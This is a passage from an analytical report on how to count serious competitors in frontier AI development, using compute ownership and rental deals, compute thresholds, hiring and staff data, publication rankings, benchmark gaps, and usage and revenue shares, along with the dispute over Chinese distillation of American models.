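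The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the American companies. It gives no estimate for rented capacity, which is the larger omission for anyone estimating what a Chinese lab could train.

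### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch had earlier estimated the share at about two thirds in its newsletter. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs.

Epoch AI works out ownership by dividing up the chips that manufacturers report selling. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits that half between companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Many of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, before sales grew sharply, so the five companies' combined share is more reliable than the split between them.

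Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other uses such as recommendation systems, image and video generation, and biology.

The September estimates, which total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly fit that finding. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five used 38 per cent of them. If it took six months, only 12 million were running and the five used about 51 per cent.

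OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is growing faster than the industry's. The world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025 alone, although Epoch AI based its 2024 figure on spending and its 2025 figure on power, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change in method.

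Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. By comparison, the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

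Differences in growth rates compound quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. If they split that 80 per cent equally, the effective number of competitors for the world's compute could not be much above three, however many other labs there were. Epoch AI does not offer this as a forecast, and notes that continued growth at this rate would eventually need a huge increase in chip production.

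### Renting from rivals

Almost all of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to somebody else, and some of the owners compete with them.

| Developer | Main sources of chips | Suppliers with a lab among the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with newer deals with Google and Amazon | Google |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 | Google, SpaceX |
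| Google DeepMind | Google, which began renting from SpaceX in October 2026 | SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, which has also signed deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius | Google |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, with some rented capacity | None known |

Google therefore has supply deals with three of DeepMind's four rivals on the list. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, though Epoch AI considers them much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

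SpaceX has gone furthest in supplying its competitors. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google pays it $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, and the neolab Reflection AI pays $150 million a month. Together, the three contracts are worth nearly $28 billion a year.

SpaceX was building quickly while it made these deals, so they may not mean it is less committed to the race, although a company determined to reach AGI first would presumably keep its chips. After handing over Colossus 1, it still had up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own lab in mid-2026, compared with the 615,000 the lab had used six months earlier. The contract with Google has since reduced that capacity, but Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to keep growing into 2027.

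A supplier has some power over a developer that rents from it, because it can refuse to provide more chips, raise the price when a contract ends, or put its own lab first when chips are scarce. Developers can protect themselves with long contracts and several suppliers. Anthropic has both, and a supplier that cut it off would lose one of its largest customers. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion.

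For judging how hard rivals push one another, the five developers still count as five, even though some rent computing power from others. Anthropic decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, even when it runs on Google's chips. Counting every supplier and its customers as one organisation would reduce the five to one, because Google rents computing power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents it to Google.

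Renting matters more for an agreement to slow down. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run none of the five labs, but they could help enforce a limit by withholding chips, or undermine it by supplying a developer that had refused to sign. Anthropic's spending commitments may also make slowing down harder, because it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for them.

### Counting models above a threshold

Some researchers count the models whose training took more than a fixed number of operations. They use such thresholds partly because laws do. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would pass various thresholds by the end of each year to 2028.

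Kumar and Manning started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divided this training compute among groups of models by size, using data from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 per cent had gone to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The largest model's share of each year's training compute had varied so much that they used a range of 5 to 50 per cent. They then added models to each size group until its compute ran out, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

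| Training operations | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives the median number of models released up to each date, with 90 per cent intervals.

The forecast is consistent with the evidence since, but there is little of it. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations and 22 more that might be. The newest models on its list date from around the middle of 2025, so the eventual total for that year should be higher than 33 and probably within the forecast range. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens more models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new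 ones in 2026.

The higher thresholds are harder to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. But the two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. No known model has passed 10²⁷, which is within the forecast range for 2026. Companies have disclosed less about their models since early 2025, so a model may have passed it without outsiders knowing.

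Counting models greatly overstates the number of developers. Twelve organisations made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Weighted by each developer's share of the models, the effective number of developers is about 7. Even 12 is too high a count of serious competitors, since it includes the oil company Aramco, with one model, and Inflection, the start-up whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024, with two. But the list has no models from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

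Epoch AI counts only separate training runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would count as one model, for example, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A list that included every released variant would be much longer without adding any developers.

A fixed threshold also becomes less informative each year, because as developers get more chips, models well behind the leaders pass it. Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold would give steadier numbers. Their median forecast has 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest model to date. That would be a better guide to the number of developers near the front, although it still counts models rather than developers.

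Developers can build capable models with less and less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would require about 10²⁴ at the slow end of that range and 3 × 10²¹ at the fast end. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says developers can avoid much of this computing through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, or by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original. They can also let a finished model do more computing on each answer, which thresholds on training compute don't count.

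More training compute does not guarantee a better model either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained with a record amount of compute, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked improvements in training methods that other labs had made. Those labs had spent a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best methods.

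## Job postings, staff numbers and research papers

Better training methods come from researchers, so some analysts judge AI developers by the people they hire and the papers they publish. Hiring and papers can both be visible before a company has trained a large model. They are also easy to track, since careers pages are public and free catalogues list papers by author and employer.

### What companies advertise for

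Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and last updated it on 25 November 2026. A daily record lets researchers date the first advertisement for a new kind of work. It also includes jobs that a company fills within weeks, which a yearly snapshot could easily miss.

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. They found far more openings in sales than in research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

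| Share of open roles | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 18% | 17% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| Technical staff who help customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 17% | 11% |
| Research, March 2026 | 7% | 12% |

OpenAI had 21 openings for chip development, about 3 per cent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings overall. Around 50 were in research and nearly 200 in sales, so the total is a poor measure of effort towards AGI.

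Individual postings are more informative. OpenAI's chip roles show that it wants its own hardware. Anthropic had no chip roles, but it was looking for engineers to oversee outside firms' data-centre construction and for three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. It was also hiring for a team that builds realistic simulations in which models learn to carry out long tasks. That work is closer to AGI research than most of what it advertised. OpenAI had seven robotics openings. DeepMind had nine, from which Denain and Hutcheson inferred that it was building a humanoid robot. OpenAI had one role selling to national security agencies, and Anthropic had two.

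The number of job postings is a poor measure of a team's size. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one posting might lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Companies also differ in which work they do in-house. xAI advertised 27 jobs for people to label and prepare training data, work that its rivals mostly outsource or recruit for less visibly.

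An archive of two companies' postings cannot reveal a third competitor, but a broader search might. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a classifier that picks out AI development jobs from US postings between January 2010 and February 2026. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* separates these jobs from those that only involve using AI tools. An unfamiliar employer with many postings for AI development jobs would deserve a closer look, but a small lab that recruits through its founders' friends may never advertise.

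### Counting staff

Epoch AI also has a database of 11 AI companies, with 51 records of staff numbers. Each record has a date and a source, and nearly all have a confidence rating. One record, based on a tax return, shows that OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016, about the threshold for a large team in the 2020 survey of AGI projects. Epoch AI (2025) reported that by September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind.

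The figures come from company statements and press reports, which appear irregularly. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept growing at their average rate over the previous six months.

Staff numbers at OpenAI and DeepMind are also difficult to compare. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside DeepMind, and that some of Google's AI researchers may work outside DeepMind too. Both problems make Google's research workforce look smaller relative to OpenAI's than it is.

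CSET measured many more companies through its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* covered 691 companies in December 2024. It combined the AI papers and patents of the previous ten years with staff numbers from LinkedIn profiles. To count as an AI worker, a person needed a job in data science or technical research and, where the job called for a degree, one in a relevant subject. These are seven of the ten companies with the most AI papers:

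| Company | AI papers | AI patents | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 4,387 | 5,924 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 4,146 | 5,598 |
| IBM | 7,978 | 9,135 | 6,536 |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10,493 | 1,010 |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 2,164 | 409 |
| Amazon | 4,026 | 1,988 | 15,009 |
| Meta | 3,032 | 1,072 | 1,902 |

IBM has more patents and AI workers than Alphabet, although few people would call it a leader in the race to AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten for papers. Alibaba appears to have published more than ten papers for each of its AI workers, compared with fewer than two at Alphabet. The most likely reason is that China blocks LinkedIn, so most of Alibaba's staff are missing from the data. ETO's *Documentation* warns users to treat workforce figures for companies outside the United States with extreme caution.

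ETO closed the tracker on 11 May 2026. Its final dataset is still available, but the staff figures in it date from late 2024.

### Researchers who change employers

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, then built a network for each year, with links showing the flow of workers from one company to another.

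AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies by AI hires took 55.8 per cent of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. Yet in the United States, only 72.6 per cent of the most central tenth of companies in the network of AI job moves were still there a year later, compared with 90.5 per cent in the network for other jobs. Some of this turnover may be noise, since AI workers make up a small part of the labour market and a few moves can change a company's rank.

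The study is weak evidence about AGI developers in particular. It covers every kind of AI job, so JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies in 2022. It leaves out China, and its data stop before most of today's neolabs existed.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps the much smaller group of people and organisations behind large language models. OpenAI is at the centre, with more people joining or leaving it than any other organisation. Many of its researchers came from Google Brain. According to the paper, such moves contributed to some of the main changes in the industry's structure.

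Anthropic is the clearest example. Its founders left OpenAI about two years before the company had a product. Founders usually have to raise money, rent chips and train a model before they have anything to sell. Their resignations are therefore often the first public sign of a new lab. Founders also take knowledge that outsiders cannot get from papers, such as which experiments failed. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on engineers who carried this kind of know-how to new employers.

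Only some departures point to new entrants. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between five labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta recruited many researchers from OpenAI in mid-2025, and later moves were mostly to Anthropic or back to OpenAI. These moves may have changed which lab was ahead, but they added no competitor. Finding new entrants would require tracking the people who left for organisations other than these five.

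Seniority is also easy to exaggerate. FutureSearch counts two of Safe Superintelligence's co-founders as senior figures from a leading lab, Daniel Levy and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Thinking Machines Lab hired many people from OpenAI, but FutureSearch could verify far fewer of them as senior. The neolab lists show that two well-known founders are enough to raise billions of dollars, so counting resignations without checking who resigned would be a poor guide to which start-ups matter.

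### Staff numbers when AI does the research

A company's headcount is a worse guide to its research capacity if AI agents do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices it charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans.

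In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, $600 a day would become about $2.5 million a day within a year, so the growth must soon slow. Even a few more doublings would make a staff count from early 2026 badly out of date as a measure of research effort.

Counting an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a researcher's would make OpenAI's research staff about four times the number on its payroll, but this overstates what the agents contributed. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers.

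Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change that 41 core contributors made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or worked differently.

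Small teams could always matter in AI research, but they used to need help to run many experiments at once. A team of 30 with enough chips can now run hundreds of agents, which would increase its use of computing power but hardly change its payroll.

### Ranking organisations by their papers

People who study publications can rank organisations by counting papers, citations, authors or acceptances at leading conferences, and each method puts a different group at the top.

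The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts English-language AI papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, using a program to identify them from their titles and abstracts. It found about 258,000 for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Where the authors' employers were known, companies contributed to 11.5 per cent of the papers and universities to 68.1 per cent.

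Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. Stanford University and Google led in 2024 with seven each, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft with five each. The number credited to industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google and Microsoft had more than six between them, so some of their papers must be in a separate category for work with universities. The fall therefore overstates how far industry has withdrawn. The list for 2024 may change as citations accumulate.

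A narrower count covers papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which developers build chatbots and agents. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industrial ones. The averages are close, at 7.9 and 8.7 papers, but the standard deviation is much larger for industry (29.05) than for universities (16.62). The effective number of publishers can be worked out from these figures:

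effective number = number of institutions ÷ (1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²)

The result is about 113 for universities and only 13 or 14 for industry. A few companies, led by Google and Microsoft, wrote most of industry's papers.

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked organisations by the number of papers on language models they published each year from 2019 to 2024. Companies dominated at first. By 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. None of these four universities is a leading developer of general AI models.

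Conference acceptances add a check on quality, because reviewers reject many submissions. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and concluded that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the research. But cities are a poor unit for counting competitors, since each contains several.

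*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), an older study, tried to separate companies' research influence from the volume of their publications. It collected 66,175 papers from between 2010 and June 2023 with authors at leading companies. To avoid favouring older papers, it counted citations only in the year of publication and the three years after. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations, but OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations per paper. Huawei ranked fourth for papers and Tencent sixth, but both had few citations per author.

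Cottier and colleagues also traced where the methods behind the ten largest publicly documented language models came from. Developers adopted Google's innovations most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. This is probably the best of the paper-based measures for judging a competitor, because it counts only research that developers have used.

It would be hard to repeat for today's models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems.

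### Withheld results and papers written with AI

A lab that finds a better training method now has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing would help its rivals. A lab can therefore publish fewer papers as it becomes more competitive. Companies produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, yet universities wrote most of the papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are all missing from the chart of the 15 organisations with the most highly cited papers.

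Secrecy is only part of the explanation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, and suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and quicker ways of publishing. A result in a company blog post is public but may never appear in a catalogue of papers.

Catalogues of papers also have gaps. Cottier and colleagues found so little usable data on OpenAI that they had to identify and label 82 more of its papers by hand. In Stanford HAI's data, the authors' country was unknown for 39 per cent of papers from 2024. The gaps are largest for new companies, because some of ETO's publication sources run months or years behind.

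AI can cause the opposite error by making an organisation look more productive than its researchers are. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 25 per cent of mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. In 6 per cent of the August preprints, they credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some authors presumably use AI without saying so, and researchers can use the same tools to write papers about AI. The average paper therefore probably represents less human work than it did a year ago, which makes comparisons between years unreliable even for organisations that publish everything.

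### Anthropic and DeepSeek before they were well known

Someone tracking senior departures from OpenAI in 2021 would have noticed Anthropic almost immediately, because a group of experienced researchers had left together to found it.

Someone relying on publication rankings would have waited much longer to notice Anthropic. The company was still too new for the paper counts that Cottier and colleagues published in 2023, although they estimated that its Claude 2 model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the third-largest training run known at the time. Anthropic had been publishing papers about its own language models since late 2021, so an attentive reader could have found it without a ranking.

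DeepSeek would have been much harder to spot through hiring. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes its staff as entirely domestic, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. No group of famous researchers had left an American lab to start it. ETO's staff figures rely on LinkedIn, Li and colleagues did not study China, and Epoch AI archives only OpenAI's and Anthropic's job postings. A researcher might have noticed DeepSeek on Chinese recruitment sites, but only if they already had a reason to look there.

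DeepSeek's papers were a better guide. The company described its models in public technical reports throughout 2024, before its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. There were too few reports to raise its position in a ranking, but readers could have learned from them that a little-known Chinese company was training large models unusually cheaply.

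## Model performance, releases and market share

Once a developer has released a model, outsiders can test how close it comes to the best model, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some testers combine many benchmarks into a single capability index. An analyst can then count the companies whose best model scores within a chosen distance of the leader's, though the count depends heavily on the distance chosen.

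### Distance in points

*Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the leading companies' best scores in mid-July on the Intelligence Index, which the firm compiles from its own benchmark runs.

| Maximum distance from the leader | Number of companies | Companies and scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59) |
| 3 points | 3 | The same, plus Moonshot AI (57) |
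| 6 points | 4 | The same, plus SpaceXAI (54) |
| 9 points | 6 | The same, plus Meta (51) and Z.ai (51) |

Moonshot and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, are Chinese. Artificial Analysis set its threshold for the frontier at a score of 50 and announced that the number of companies there had grown from two to six in six weeks. With a threshold of 52, the count would have been four. Google was not among the six, although its lab had more computing power at the end of 2025 than any of the others except OpenAI. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon directly behind Anthropic's best model. A count on a single date can easily miss a strong company that is between releases.

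A fixed score is also a poor cut-off because testers keep changing the index. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's best model 60 and Google's and Anthropic's 57, and the top two scores among open-weight models were 54 and 52. At least five companies were above 50. By early June only two were, because Artificial Analysis had rescaled the index. Thinking Machines' Inkling model scored 41 when it came out and about 25 after a rescaling.

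The version that Artificial Analysis introduced in the autumn has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Raschka, 2026). Raschka, who catalogues model designs, warns that a change in score between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

In October, the top five entries on the preceding version scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. Xiaomi's open-weight model scored 46 and Thinking Machines' best model 26. A cut-off of five points below the top score would have excluded both companies, and one of 12 points would have included Xiaomi. Including Thinking Machines would have required a cut-off of 32 points, which would be too loose to mean much.

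Those five entries may have come from fewer than five companies, because testers list several models from one company and sometimes one model several times. In mid-November, the top three entries on the Intelligence Index were all Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. Epoch AI's *Models*, which uses a different index, had six entries from OpenAI and four from Anthropic in its top ten in early September.

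Different companies can lead when models are ranked on a single skill. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. In late November, Anthropic had nine of the top 15 entries and Meta had two, while Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google had one each. OpenAI had none, although it had just released the model ranked second on the overall index. The best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot were within 10 points of one another, inside the margins of error of about 26 points.

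### Distance in months

A gap in months is easier to interpret, since it gives a rough idea of how long a leader could pause before somebody caught up. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's scores from mid-June 2026.

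| Company | Best score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Of these nine companies, two were within three months of the leader, four within six months, seven within nine months and all nine within a year. If OpenAI had spent three extra months on safety testing, one rival would have been close enough to overtake it, and nine extra months would have raised that number to six, assuming that the rivals kept improving at the usual rate and OpenAI made no progress.

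The scores are reported with decimals but are not that precise. Meta's confidence interval runs from about 151 to 162, so its true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly nine months.

The gap also jumps whenever a leader releases a new model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the top score was 157.9 and Kimi K2.6 was about 5.6 months behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 8.5 months.

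Another way to measure the gap is to find when the leaders first reached the follower's score, but they have rarely had exactly that score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to handle this. Analysts can use the leading model just below the follower, which overstates the gap, use the one just above, which understates it, or fit smooth curves to both sets of scores. For Kimi K2.6, the model just below was GPT-5 Pro, six and a half months older, and the one just above was Gemini 3 Pro, five months older. Estimates of Kimi K2.6's lag range from 5 to 8.5 months across reasonable methods.

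By early September, OpenAI's top score on Epoch AI's list had reached 166, and Anthropic was the only other company with a model above 158. The number of companies within six months of the frontier had fallen from four to two. In July, Artificial Analysis had announced growth from two companies to six, so the two indices gave opposite impressions that summer.

The Arena leaderboard measures popularity by asking people to choose between two models' answers without telling them which models wrote them. Stanford HAI (2026) reported that four companies were within 25 points of one another in March, with Anthropic first at 1,503, xAI second at 1,495 and OpenAI fourth at 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, but people would still prefer its answer nearly four times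 in ten. xAI, which became SpaceXAI, was second on Arena but last of the nine companies on Epoch AI's index three months later. People's preferences in ordinary conversation are probably a poor guide to which model is best at difficult research.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A company three months behind could therefore take the lead with its next release, so a cut-off stricter than about three months would make little sense.

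### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. The gap was probably shorter in months because the leaders had sped up, with the top score rising by nearly 8 points in the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that faster rate, Google and Meta would have been a little over four months behind in June, and SpaceXAI about eight.

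The gap seems to be wider for some skills. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in attacking and defending computer systems. The best of them was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

Two government bodies have also tested cyber capabilities. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the open-weight gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

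Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between the United States and China is similar to the gap between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the top of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025, but the scores from June show a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months older.

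### Releases, usage and revenue

Performance indices rank companies by their best model. Shares of releases, usage and revenue measure how much each company produces or sells, and they give very different levels of concentration.

| What the shares measure | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | About 490 | About 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 1,150 | About 9 |
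| Computing power of five American labs, end of 2025 | About 2,220 | 4.5 |
| AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese firms | At least 4,150 | At most 2.4 |

The top two rows come from *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of the AI supply chain. Few people would name twenty leaders in the race to AGI, or even nine. The release figure is high partly because minor models count as much as flagships. The sample's definition of "frontier" is also loose, since it includes 164 models from a single year, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American.

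The largest provider had 19 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, and no other reached 16 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who want to switch between models, which makes usage look more evenly spread than it is. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy directly from Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence* also omits the combined share of the smallest providers when it adds up the squared shares, so the true concentration index may be somewhat higher and the effective number of providers somewhat lower.

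Revenue is far more concentrated. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If these eight companies were the whole market, the two American companies would have about 91 per cent of it. The effective number would be at most 2.4, which assumes that revenue is split equally within each country's group. Adding Google, Meta and SpaceX would raise that number, but their AI revenue is hard to isolate because all three have large businesses outside AI.

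Chinese models drew about two thirds of OpenRouter's activity, but their makers earn little revenue, partly because they charge less. In July, GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Other companies can also host an open-weight model and charge for it. It is probably better to use usage to judge which companies put pressure on the leaders' prices, and revenue to judge which can pay for the next generation of chips.

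### Followers that learn from the leaders

Some of the companies a few months behind may owe part of their position to distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to its code or parameters. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

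On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and neither gave a figure for how much distillation had helped.

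Chinese developers do not seem to rely only on distilling other companies' models. A company that did would struggle to reach AGI first, because it would always be waiting for somebody else's next model. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's best model. Moonshot could not easily have trained on the private questions, and imitating OpenAI's model would be unlikely to produce a better one, although Moonshot could still have learned from Anthropic's. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

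Even a follower that relied heavily on distillation could be a serious competitor if its low prices pushed the leaders to release sooner. GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level in early July. Within about a week, OpenAI and Meta released models that matched its score at a lower cost per task, though they may have planned to do so anyway.

How much Chinese developers depend on American models matters more for an agreement to slow down. If the American official is right, a pause by the leading American companies would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have no stronger models to learn from. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese companies would keep improving through their own research and could overtake a leader that had paused, perhaps within a year.

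### When the neolabs might catch up

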